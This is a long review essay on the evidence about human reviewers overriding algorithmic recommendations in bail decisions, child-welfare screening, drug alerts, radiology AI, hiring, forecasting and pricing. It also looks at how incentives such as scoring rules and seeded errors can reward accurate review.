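Albright argues that the recommendation changed what judges stood to lose, as well as telling them how risky a defendant was. If it had only told them the risk, it should have made no difference to judges who already knew it. In her model, a judge who sets lenient bail loses reputation if the defendant commits misconduct. A judge who sets money bail is also worse off if the defendant ends up in jail, but nobody can show that the detention was a mistake.

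Suppose that half of the defendants given money bail can't pay it, and that a judge loses 1 unit for each detention. With money bail, she then loses 0.5 units per defendant on average. If she loses 5 units when a released defendant commits misconduct, lenient bail is better for her only when the risk of misconduct is below 10%. Now suppose that the legislature recommends leniency and takes half the blame for misconduct. The judge then loses only 2.5 units, and lenient bail is better for her up to a risk of 20%, so she releases more people even though her assessment of each defendant hasn't changed.

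Albright's results fit this account but don't establish it. They count against the theory that recommendations only convey predictions. Judges may also have become more lenient because they learned from the law what the legislature wanted, or because setting money bail now required a reason. The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. For example, judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

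The same reasoning implies that departing from a recommendation can be risky for officials. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained partly that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. Unlike the wish to look competent, fear of such criticism discourages overrides. A bonus for correct overrides might offset that fear.

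But blame discourages some overrides more than others. A judge risks much less by detaining someone against a recommendation to release than by releasing someone against a recommendation to detain, because a mistaken detention stays hidden. A bonus for any override would encourage both kinds. In the mid-Atlantic city, overrides that detained people were nearly always wrong.

But fear of blame can't fully explain judges' behaviour. The judges in that city overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, even though fear of blame should make them most reluctant to override those. In Kentucky, judges still set money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

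### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Green cites reviewers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as evidence that people can correct a tool's errors. These reviewers answer calls about possible child abuse and neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a screening tool has used county records to give most calls a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the county is to later take a child in the family into care, or receive another call about them. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or more, the tool flags the call, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

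The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores. Showing workers wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical.

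Workers did not follow the displayed scores blindly. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations suggest that they were right to treat these calls differently. The county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

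For calls that should have been flagged, workers also investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for being taken into care was more than 12 points too low.

There was less evidence that workers spotted scores that were too high. They chose not to investigate 34% of all flagged calls and 43% of those flagged by mistake. If a flag counts as wrong whenever the tool miscalculated the score, their catch rate was 43% and their wrong-override rate was slightly under 34%, not a large difference.

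#### What the workers could see

The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct information, so they didn't need to notice that a score was wrong. A worker who ignored the score and read the file would have made similar decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was an important reason for the good results. They also point out that the workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and that people hired later might not do so well.

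Even the correct score is a prediction, so a worker who agrees with it may still be wrong. Investigation outcomes are better evidence, but they exist only for calls that workers chose to investigate, so the study can't show how many children the workers missed.

#### The follow-up

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in a later paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 23,626 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. They accounted for the time of year, the type of allegation and which worker handled the call.

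They found that workers hadn't simply ignored the tool. Among calls whose correct score warranted a flag, the share investigated rose from 65% before the tool was introduced to 77% afterward. Among the other calls, the share fell from 61% to 49%.

The follow-up also showed that the fault did not affect calls at random. The odds of investigation were about 1.7 times as high for calls with scores that were too low as for calls with the same correct score and no error. Among investigated calls, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high. These families seem to have been at greater risk than the correct score indicated. Fogliato and colleagues take this as strong evidence that workers avoided errors of omission, since they used other information to find the families who needed help. But it means the fault isn't a clean experiment, because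 the calls it affected may have sounded more serious to begin with.

The results for flags are less encouraging. A flag shown by mistake raised the odds of an investigation to about 2.4 times those of similar calls without a flag, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. The evidence is weak, because only 41 referrals had a mistaken flag and the differences didn't meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Fogliato and colleagues see a possible sign of automation bias. Alternatively, workers may have recognised the mistake but decided it wasn't worth asking a supervisor about.

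Workers can be sceptical of a wrong flag and still give it too much weight, so this result is consistent with the earlier finding that they were more likely to reject a flag if it was wrong. That finding came from comparing calls that all had a flag. The second paper compared calls that shouldn't have had one, and found that a mistaken flag probably still influenced the decision.

The workers' choices also led to a smaller racial gap in investigations than the tool's scores alone would have. Once they had the tool, they investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls. If the county had investigated the same number of calls but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the rates would have been 66% and 51%. A smaller gap may be fairer, but it doesn't by itself show that the decisions were more accurate.

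#### Why the two settings differ

The bail judges mostly did worse than their algorithm, while the call workers corrected many of their tool's mistakes. These results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with those of an algorithm that was working as intended. The child-welfare researchers looked at whether workers followed scores that a technical fault had distorted. They didn't test whether the workers made better decisions than the tool would have made without the fault. The workers could have corrected the faulty scores and still overridden too many good ones.

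The errors also differed in kind. The hotline's tool had used false data, and the workers could see the correct data. Even with accurate data, a bail algorithm can't predict with certainty who will miss court, and the judges had little information beyond the report. Reviewers are probably much better at correcting a score based on false data than at improving a prediction based on accurate data.

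### Probation officers' overrides

Officials who prepare or use risk assessments also tend to override them with harsher decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial services officers recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) studied overrides in the US federal probation system in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*. A risk assessment assigns each person a level that helps determine how closely an officer supervises them, and the officer can change that level. When officers changed it, they nearly always raised it. People whose level was raised were rearrested at rates closer to those expected for their original level, so the overrides made the classification a worse predictor of rearrest.

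Some of these overrides followed federal policy rather than the officer's own judgement. The policy provides for closer supervision of certain groups, including people convicted of sex offences, even if their risk score is low. Such an override doesn't measure how well an officer can spot a wrong score. It may also be reasonable even if the person is unlikely to reoffend, if the feared offence is serious enough. An audit of officers' predictive accuracy would therefore need to separate the overrides that policy required from those the officers chose.

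Rearrest rates are an imperfect test even of the overrides that officers chose. Closer supervision might prevent some offences, making a correct override look unnecessary. It might also lead officers to discover offences they would otherwise have missed, so an override could look correct when it was unnecessary.

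## How accurate overrides are in medicine, hiring and business planning

Doctors override most of the drug-safety warnings their prescribing software shows, and for some kinds of warning they are nearly always right to do so. Managers who override hiring tests, sales forecasts and automated prices have a more mixed record.

### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software can check the order against the patient's allergies, age, kidney function and other medicines. If it finds a possible problem, it shows an alert, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found average override rates between 46% and 96%.

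Rates this high could mean that most alerts are useless, or that doctors dismiss them unread. To find out, researchers (mostly pharmacists and physicians) reviewed patients' records and judged the overrides against criteria based on guidelines and earlier studies. When two people judged the same overrides, they agreed closely, so they evidently applied the criteria consistently, though the criteria could still be wrong.

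Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts for outpatients. Doctors overrode about 53% of them, and an average of 53% of the overrides were appropriate, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, a short summary of the study. The share of overrides that were appropriate varied very widely between types of alert. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from Poly and colleagues' review, and the last two are calculated by multiplying them.

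| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | All alerts rightly overridden | All alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 71% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 23% | 5% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85% | 57% | 48% | 37% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 79% | 39% | 31% | 48% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 7% | 53% |
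| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 9% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides.

The high override rate for allergy alerts was mostly necessary. At least 71% of these alerts called for a change that the patient didn't need, and the true share is higher if doctors also accepted some needless alerts. A hospital that capped overrides at 50% would have made doctors change at least a fifth of these orders needlessly. By contrast, doctors overrode at least three quarters of the correct kidney alerts. Rewarding doctors for intervening would have made little sense in either case, because the allergy alerts needed fixing and doctors needed to accept more of the kidney alerts.

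A hospital also can't assume that figures from elsewhere apply to it. In a separate study of hospital inpatients by Nanji and colleagues, 62% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts were appropriate, compared with 12% among the outpatients. Hospital staff can watch patients closely, which may make it safer to give a risky drug combination. Across all the studies in the review, the share of drug-interaction overrides that were appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%, although the 0% is based on only 15 overrides.

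#### What counts as appropriate

An appropriate override doesn't always mean that the alert was wrong. The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A doctor who promises to monitor the patient may agree that the risk is real but think the drug is still worth giving. The software only let doctors change the order or override the alert, so it recorded this partial agreement as an override. Some of the "wrong" alerts in the table may therefore have helped by prompting the doctor to order a blood test.

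Acceptances can be just as misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many physicians accepted an alert and then ordered the same drug again. The researchers counted an alert as overridden if the same patient received an identical prescription within 48 hours. An auditor who looked only at the response to each alert would have recorded these cases as compliance.

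Five of the 23 studies in the review looked for harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides of these alerts to more harm.

#### Who overrides most

The usual explanation for wrong overrides is alert fatigue, in which doctors who see many pointless alerts stop reading the useful ones. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 alerts about drugs that could be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function, and its results fit this explanation. Doctors who triggered 20 or fewer of these alerts overrode 70% of them on average, and the 40 doctors who triggered more overrode 90.5%.

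In a sample of 289 overrides of kidney alerts, only 29.4% were appropriate, and the share was slightly lower among the 25 doctors who overrode most often. But doctors who trigger many of these alerts probably treat sicker patients, so the comparison doesn't show that seeing more alerts made anyone careless.

If fatigue is the cause, removing useless alerts should improve doctors' responses to the remaining ones. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with the alerts that doctors most often override appropriately, those about allergies, duplicate drugs and preferred drugs. For example, software may warn that a patient is on two blood thinners when the doctor is stopping one and starting the other. If a hospital corrected this fault, doctors would no longer need to override such alerts.

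### Radiologists and AI

Drug alerts mostly come from fixed rules, but an AI system that reads scans gives a probability, and the radiologist has to decide how much weight to give it. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) found that seeing an AI's predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analyses their data and describes the radiologists as showing *automation neglect*, meaning that they gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information.

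Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's result is 16 times as likely if the patient has the disease as if they don't. The radiologist should multiply the odds by 16, which makes them 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist who gives the result half the weight it deserves (on the logarithmic scale these models usually use) multiplies the odds by only 4 and ends up at 50%. They might then dismiss a finding that is 80% likely to be right. Giving the AI too little weight also protects patients when it is wrong, which is partly why this neglect can go unnoticed.

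Radiologists could also make the opposite mistake by treating the AI's agreement as a fully independent second opinion, which would make them too confident in the shared answer. Both readings are based on the same image, so a blurred patch may cause errors in both.

The 2023 results come from an experiment on how radiologists responded to an older generation of AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that gradually introduced a tool for finding pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). The radiologists read more than 100,000 scans. They agreed with the tool 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't.

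The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the tool's clot flags, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. If 30% of the flags were false throughout, the radiologists began at about the right rate and later accepted at least 18 false flags in every 100. If only 12% were false, they began by rejecting at least 18 correct flags in every 100 and then learned to trust the tool. The fall in overrides could therefore mean growing overreliance or fading algorithm aversion.

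Other results from the same hospitals are inconclusive. Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled, which might have encouraged shortcuts, but diagnosis speed and patient mortality stayed stable. Mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy, because an unnecessary course of blood thinners or a small missed clot usually won't kill the patient.

Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they were reading very different scans, at least some must have been making many mistakes. Agreement was highest among radiologists who engaged with the AI a moderate amount, and lower among those who engaged with it very little or a great deal. Female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male ones to override the tool, but none of these differences shows which radiologists were right.

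Researchers can calculate separate figures for right and wrong AI output only if they know the correct answer to each case, as Schlicker and colleagues did in their heart-sound experiment. Hospital studies have realistic working conditions, but the researchers often don't know the correct answers.

### Managers who hire against a test

Employers have the same missing-outcome problem as courts and lenders, because nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed in the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, worked around this by comparing managers. They studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red, but managers still chose whom to hire. A manager made an exception by, for example, hiring a yellow applicant when a green applicant was not hired.

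The test seems to have worked. In an early draft, Hoffman and colleagues estimated that workers stayed about 15% longer after firms introduced it.

Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner. Managers may have good reasons for an exception, such as noticing in an interview that a yellow applicant is unusually keen or that a green one plans to move away. But if they made exceptions only when they knew something useful, the hires of managers who made more of them would have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

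The managers may have accepted shorter service to get workers who were better in other ways, but the researchers thought this unlikely to explain the result. Managers who ignore a test may also be worse to work for, so their staff leave early regardless of who was hired. That could account for part of the difference, though bad hiring choices seem a more natural explanation.

The result is an average across each manager's hires, so many individual exceptions could still have been right. It also differs from the findings on bail, where better and worse judges overrode at similar rates. In these firms, the number of exceptions a manager made was some indication of the quality of their decisions. A firm that rewarded managers for departing from the test's recommendations would probably have been rewarding its worst recruiters.

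### Adjustments to sales forecasts

Sales forecasts are good for studying overrides because they can be checked against actual sales, which are usually known within months and don't depend on which forecast was right. A computer predicts how many units of a product will sell, and a forecaster may change the number before the sales happen.

Forecast accuracy is a matter of degree, measured by how far the forecast is from actual sales. Adjusting a computer's forecast reduces the error only if the change is toward actual sales and is less than twice the original error. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give the example of a computer that predicts 600 units and a forecaster who raises this to 650. Customers buy 580, so the adjustment increases the error from 20 units to 70. Lowering the forecast would have reduced the error only if the new figure stayed above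 560.

Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. They also interviewed forecasters and sat in on meetings. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. The food company adjusted 91%, while the retailer, whose four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to get through each week, adjusted about 8%. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

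Outside the retailer, this work reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points, so the overrides helped overall. But the benefit came from certain kinds of adjustment:

- Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or did some damage.
- Lowering a forecast helped much more often than raising it.
- More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction.

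Fildes and Goodwin think that forecasters make large changes only when they have solid information, because a large mistake attracts the attention of senior managers. The fear of blame that discourages judges from releasing people may be useful in forecasting, since it discourages changes made for weak reasons. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor record of increases to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. If the three companies had allowed only reductions, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6. That calculation uses hindsight, and Fildes and Goodwin don't recommend banning increases, since a company about to run a promotion has to be able to raise its forecast.

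*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports the same pattern in a fuller analysis of data from four companies, and adds that small adjustments often damaged accuracy.

#### Adjusting forecasts to look busy

Some of the changes were so small that Fildes and Goodwin suspected forecasters of making them to show they were doing their job. A consultant also told them that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, then accept the rest because they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting.

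If that is right, the forecasters' wish to look useful led to both kinds of bad review in a single afternoon, as they first made needless changes and then approved forecasts without checking them. This evidence is only anecdotal, though, and tiny adjustments can't do much harm, so the main harm was probably wasted time.

#### A forecast that wasn't a forecast

When the retailer's forecasters raised a forecast, the average percentage error rose from 32% to 65%, and 83% of these upward adjustments were either too large or in the wrong direction.

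But the forecasters were trying to estimate how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, not to predict sales, so they deliberately aimed high. Running out of a product can cost more than having some left over, and a forecaster who takes that into account should accept a larger average error. An auditor who compared the overrides with sales would have called most of them wrong without learning whether the shops held the right amount of stock. Still, the forecasters were at fault for never deciding what chance of running out was acceptable, because without that they couldn't check their own work either.

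#### What later data add

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Adjustments that raised a forecast were more likely to make it worse, while those that lowered it usually helped, especially when they were large.

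The researchers also looked for signs that forecasters used relevant information the computer lacked, which is the main justification for letting people adjust forecasts. They found only weak evidence of this. Forecasters seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. Statistically correcting the adjusted forecasts for people's usual biases did improve the results, so the adjustments apparently contained some useful information, mixed with errors regular enough for a computer to remove.

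### Overriding automated prices and stock orders

Even with sales forecasts, an override may change the outcome, because a shop can't sell stock it didn't order. The cleanest way to deal with this is to let people propose overrides and then block some at random. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) did this at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*.

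Zalando's algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country to maximize profit within a revenue target. Managers who specialize in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it, but only to lower the price. They may do this because they have noticed a trend that isn't in the data. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

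The managers were also at a disadvantage because they always proposed the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm could choose a different one for each.

#### Two experiments

The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, Huelden and colleagues included only the half of the managers' overrides that looked worst, judged by predicted profit margins at the managers' prices and at the algorithm's. They randomly blocked some of these overrides without telling the managers. Blocking an override raised prices by about 30%, cut sales by 65% and revenue by 60%, and increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because half of these products were making a loss at the managers' prices, so overall profit was probably small to start with.

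The second experiment covered around 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group. Among products that managers had tried to discount, prices rose by about 14% and revenue fell by 38%, but the change in profit was not statistically significant.

This average combined two opposite effects. Blocking the half of the overrides that the prediction rated more highly reduced profit. Blocking the other half seemed to increase profit, as in the first experiment, although this time the effect wasn't statistically significant. So before an override took effect, the company could tell roughly whether the manager's judgement would help or hurt profit.

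Both experiments lasted about two weeks. Managers often discount a product to get rid of excess stock, and part of the benefit may come at the end of the season, when the shop has less left to clear. A short trial could therefore make discounts look worse than they are.

#### When managers know more than the system

In another field experiment, at a car parts retailer, managers' overrides significantly reduced profitability overall, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). But managers did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A tool has little history to learn from when a product is new, so a manager's experience is more useful.

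Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) found a different kind of useful override in a supermarket chain. Their paper, *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, covers 19,417 combinations of product and store. Store managers regularly changed the automated orders to move deliveries from busy days to quieter ones. The system aimed to minimize costs, and the researchers expected managers to depart from it if their own incentives differed. They concluded that the managers added value by considering two factors the system ignored. A head office that assumed the system's orders were correct would have counted all these changes as errors.

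Supermarket staff can also make consistent errors. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes staff who reduce the system's proposed order just after a product has sold out, which hurts performance, and attributes the cuts to censorship bias. If a shop sells all 40 of its loaves, the staff see sales of 40, although 60 customers may have wanted one. Someone who takes 40 as the true demand will think the system is ordering too much, override it, and run out again.

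#### Incentives and old habits

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a research team's summary of its work with a large retailer, reports that managers' overrides improved forecasts when there was little historical data or a lot of uncertainty, but made them worse when other people in the business pressured the managers or when the managers had misaligned incentives.

People also override good advice for reasons other than bad incentives. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied the managers who set clearance prices at the fashion chain Zara. A new pricing system increased revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but after Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers ignored its recommendations too often.

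Before the system arrived, Zara's managers had set prices based on how long the stock would last, and they kept doing so even though the system was designed to maximize revenue. Caro and de Tejada Cuenca found that misaligned incentives didn't cause the overrides. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers were 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommended price for each extra week a product would take to sell out. They also departed from it more when they had more prices to set. Managers of franchised shops tended, if anything, to rely on the system more when they were busy.

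Zara responded by changing what managers saw on the screen. It first displayed the revenue measure that the system was maximizing, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%, and overall revenue also rose. A bonus for overriding would have rewarded a habit that was already losing the company money, while a fine for every override would have discouraged the useful ones too.

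### When people and AI together do better than either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Results were worse in decision tasks, which include reviewing a recommendation, than in tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing.

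Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was more accurate.

It is difficult for a reviewer and an AI system together to be more accurate than either alone. Suppose that each case has two possible answers, that the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer is right 80% of the time working alone, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 26 cases in 100, and the AI will be right in 18 of those. A reviewer who always defers to the AI gets 90 cases right. To do better, the reviewer has to override the AI mostly in the eight cases where it is wrong, rather than in the 18 where it is right.

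If the accuracies are swapped, the reviewer and the system still disagree in 26 cases, but the reviewer is right in 18 of them. A reviewer who always trusts their own judgement gets 90 cases right, and needs to spot only a few of their own mistakes to do better. People who lean towards their own answers, as the radiologists did in 2023, would therefore lose accuracy with a good system and might gain some with a poor one. This is a plausible explanation of the pattern, though many of the experiments differed in other ways too.

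This standard is strict, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its software is better, and a person with AI can do much better than a person alone but still worse than the AI. The experiments all tested systems that are now several generations old. If AI has improved more than reviewers have since then, more organisations are now in the situation where review tended to lower performance.

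The heart-sound experiment, from 2026, is a more recent case in which adding a person lowered a good system's accuracy.

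## Paying for good review without paying for wrong interventions

A hospital wants its radiologists to check each scan, override the automated finding when it is probably wrong, and otherwise leave it alone. A flat bonus for each override encourages wrong overrides, while a fixed salary gives radiologists no financial reason to check. Other designs change what reviewers earn, when they may override, or who checks their work.

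### Charging for both kinds of mistake

The simplest alternative is a fixed fee for each case, with a deduction for each mistake in proportion to its harm. Suppose a missed error does three times as much harm as a wrong override, so the hospital deducts £3 for the first and £1 for the second. A radiologist who thinks a finding is 30% likely to be wrong expects to lose 90p by accepting it and 70p by overriding it. At 20%, the expected losses are 60p and 80p. Overriding has the smaller expected deduction above 25%, which is also where it does less expected harm. Medicare's recovery auditors face no such deduction, since they return only their fee when a hospital wins its appeal.

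This is still pay for accuracy, though, so keeping reviewers attentive gets more expensive as the system improves.

The hospital also has to find out which decisions were wrong. It could check a random 5% of cases and multiply the deductions by 20, so that each mistake would still cost the radiologist the same on average. But it would have to check acceptances and overrides at the same rate. Suppose the deduction is £1 for each mistake found, and the hospital checks every override but only 5% of acceptances. Accepting a finding that is certainly wrong then costs the radiologist only 5p on average, so the radiologist does best to override only when at least 95% sure the finding is wrong. An audit that concentrates on overrides can therefore deter most of the overrides that are needed.

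Even balanced penalties may make people too cautious about overriding. Suppose a radiologist earns £1 for a correct decision, gets another £2 if it was an override, and loses £2 for a wrong override. Overriding pays more on average when the chance that the system is wrong is above 50%, but this threshold rises to 62.5% for someone who minds losing money twice as much as they enjoy gaining it. The hospital could add £2 to the pay for every case. The differences in pay would stay the same, but a wrong override would earn nothing instead of losing £2. This is expensive, and some people would still regard the smaller payment as a loss.

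### Paying for an honest probability

A reviewer can also leave the override to the organisation. For each scan, the radiologist reports q, the probability that the tool's finding is wrong, and the hospital overrides the finding if q is above its threshold. It pays by a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which people expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. One such formula pays, in pounds:

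1 − (q − w)²

Here w is 1 if the finding turns out to be wrong and 0 if it turns out to be right. Suppose the radiologist believes that the probability of error is 30%:

| Probability reported | Pay if the finding is wrong | Pay if the finding is right | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0p | 100p | 70p |
| 30% | 51p | 91p | 79p |
| 60% | 84p | 64p | 70p |

The radiologist earns the most on average by reporting the probability they believe, and average pay falls by the square of the gap between the report and that belief. Pay doesn't depend on whether the hospital overrides the finding. When the radiologist reports a 30% chance that the finding is wrong, the hospital should accept it if missing an error and overriding a correct finding are equally bad, but override it if missing an error is nine times as bad.

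The formula also rewards evidence that doesn't change the decision. The reviewer in the earlier worked example has a d′ of 1.5 and checks a system that is wrong 10% of the time. Checking each case instead of reporting 10% for all of them raises this reviewer's average pay by about 2.2p per case, compared with 1.2p under a £1 fee for each correct final decision. A check that raises the estimated probability of error from 10% to 40% is worth something to the reviewer, even if the hospital still accepts the finding.

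The main weakness is that small exaggerations cost the radiologist almost nothing. If the hospital overrides at 10% and the radiologist believes the probability is 8%, reporting 11% costs less than a tenth of a penny, which someone who wants praise for catching errors would hardly notice. A bigger prize raises this cost, but the hospital still shouldn't praise people for the overrides that follow from their reports.

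People who dislike risk also have a reason to report a probability closer to 50%, where the formula pays 75p whatever happens. The hospital can avoid this by paying in lottery tickets, so that a score of 0.79 gives a 79% chance of a fixed prize. The reviewer either wins the prize or doesn't, so the best plan is to maximise the chance of winning.

A scoring rule still requires knowing the right answer, and the incentive is weaker when errors are rare. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who identifies every error earns only about 1p more per case than one who reports a 1% chance of error every time without looking.

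### Planting errors

Seeded cases supply both known answers and a steady number of errors. Yin and colleagues propose replacing the AI's output with a wrong one in a small random share of cases, and paying a bonus whenever the reviewer answers one of those cases correctly. The reviewer knows how often this happens but not which cases it affects. Ordinary spot checks don't have the same effect, because they test reviewers on the system's normal output, which may nearly always be right.

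Yin and colleagues prove that a reviewer will keep adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the expected bonus. In their simplest illustration, reaching a catch rate of h takes effort worth h²/2. If this is in pounds, catching every error takes effort worth 50p per case. A reviewer who cares only about average pay then chooses:

catch rate = share of cases with planted errors × bonus

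With planted errors in 5% of cases and a £12 bonus for each one caught, the catch rate is 60%. The bonuses cost an average of 36p per case, however accurate the real system is. In the same model, if the real system is wrong 1% of the time, a fee for each right decision would have to be about £60 to reach the same catch rate.

This guarantee covers effort and catches, but not wrong overrides, which the model assumes don't happen. If there are only two possible answers, reversing every recommendation unread would earn 60p per case for no effort, while honest checking earns 36p for effort worth 18p. Blind reversal doesn't work if there are many possible answers, because the bonus requires choosing the right one. Even then, reviewers lose nothing by changing a right answer on a weak suspicion.

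#### Seeding right recommendations too

An organisation can close this gap by seeding right recommendations as well and deducting money when a reviewer overturns one. The proportions matter. If there are two possible answers and only seeded cases affect pay, a reviewer earns most by overriding when the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong recommendation than from a right one:

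(number of right seeds × deduction) / (number of planted errors × bonus)

If a system is wrong 10% of the time, and missed errors and wrong overrides are equally bad, this ratio should be 9. The table shows the results of other ratios for a reviewer who has a d′ of 1.5 and maximises their pay.

| Seeded cases | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors only | 100% | 100% | 90% |
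| One right seed per planted error, bonus equal to deduction | 77% | 23% | 23% |
| Nine right seeds per planted error, bonus equal to deduction | 24% | 1.3% | 8.8% |

A half-and-half mix with equal payments more than doubles the error rate, because it rewards reviewers as if half of the real recommendations were wrong. The hospital could keep that mix if it made the deduction nine times the bonus. For a system that is wrong 1% of the time, the hospital would need either 99 right seeds for every planted error or, with the half-and-half mix, a deduction of 99 times the bonus.

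Scoring reviewers' probability reports on the seeded cases avoids this problem. The hospital could make half of the seeds wrong and ask reviewers, "If this were a seeded case, how likely is it that the recommendation would be wrong?" An answer of 80% means the evidence favours an error by 4 to 1. If the real system is wrong 10% of the time, the odds of an error before seeing the evidence are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. The hospital can then apply its own threshold for intervening.

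If 5% of cases are seeds and each earns up to £20 under the same formula, checking with a d′ of 1.5 adds about 9.5p per case to the reviewer's average pay, however rarely the real system fails. Many people would be bad at giving probabilities at first, but the hospital can use the seeds to measure how often a reviewer's "80%" is right and correct for habitual over- or underconfidence.

#### Whether reviewers can spot the seeds

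Exam boards in England already use seeded cases to monitor their markers. According to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), a report by the exams regulator Ofqual, about 5% of the answers that examiners mark on screen typically have a previously agreed mark that the examiners can't see. Because examiners mark each answer from scratch, comparing their marks with the agreed ones reveals both harshness and leniency.

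Planting convincing errors in a system's output is harder. Yin and colleagues suggest two methods. An organisation can alter right outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes the system would never make. Or it can reuse past errors that people corrected. These look natural, but because somebody has already noticed them, reviewers may catch them more often than the system's other errors. Similarly, if the right seeds are all clear-cut, the deduction does little to discourage wrong overrides in doubtful cases.

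The incentive is weaker, but still works, when reviewers can sometimes recognise planted errors. If they think an ordinary-looking case has a 4% chance of containing a planted error, instead of 5%, the catch rate in the example falls from 60% to 48%. The scheme fails completely only if they can identify the planted errors before doing any work. Yin and colleagues reply that recognising a planted error usually requires checking the output, which is what the organisation wants reviewers to do.

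In tests on survey and protein data, the scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 70–80%. It still did better than the alternatives when reviewers responded to the bonus only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as expected. But these reviewers were simulations that followed the model's rules and never overturned a right answer, so the results don't show how people would respond.

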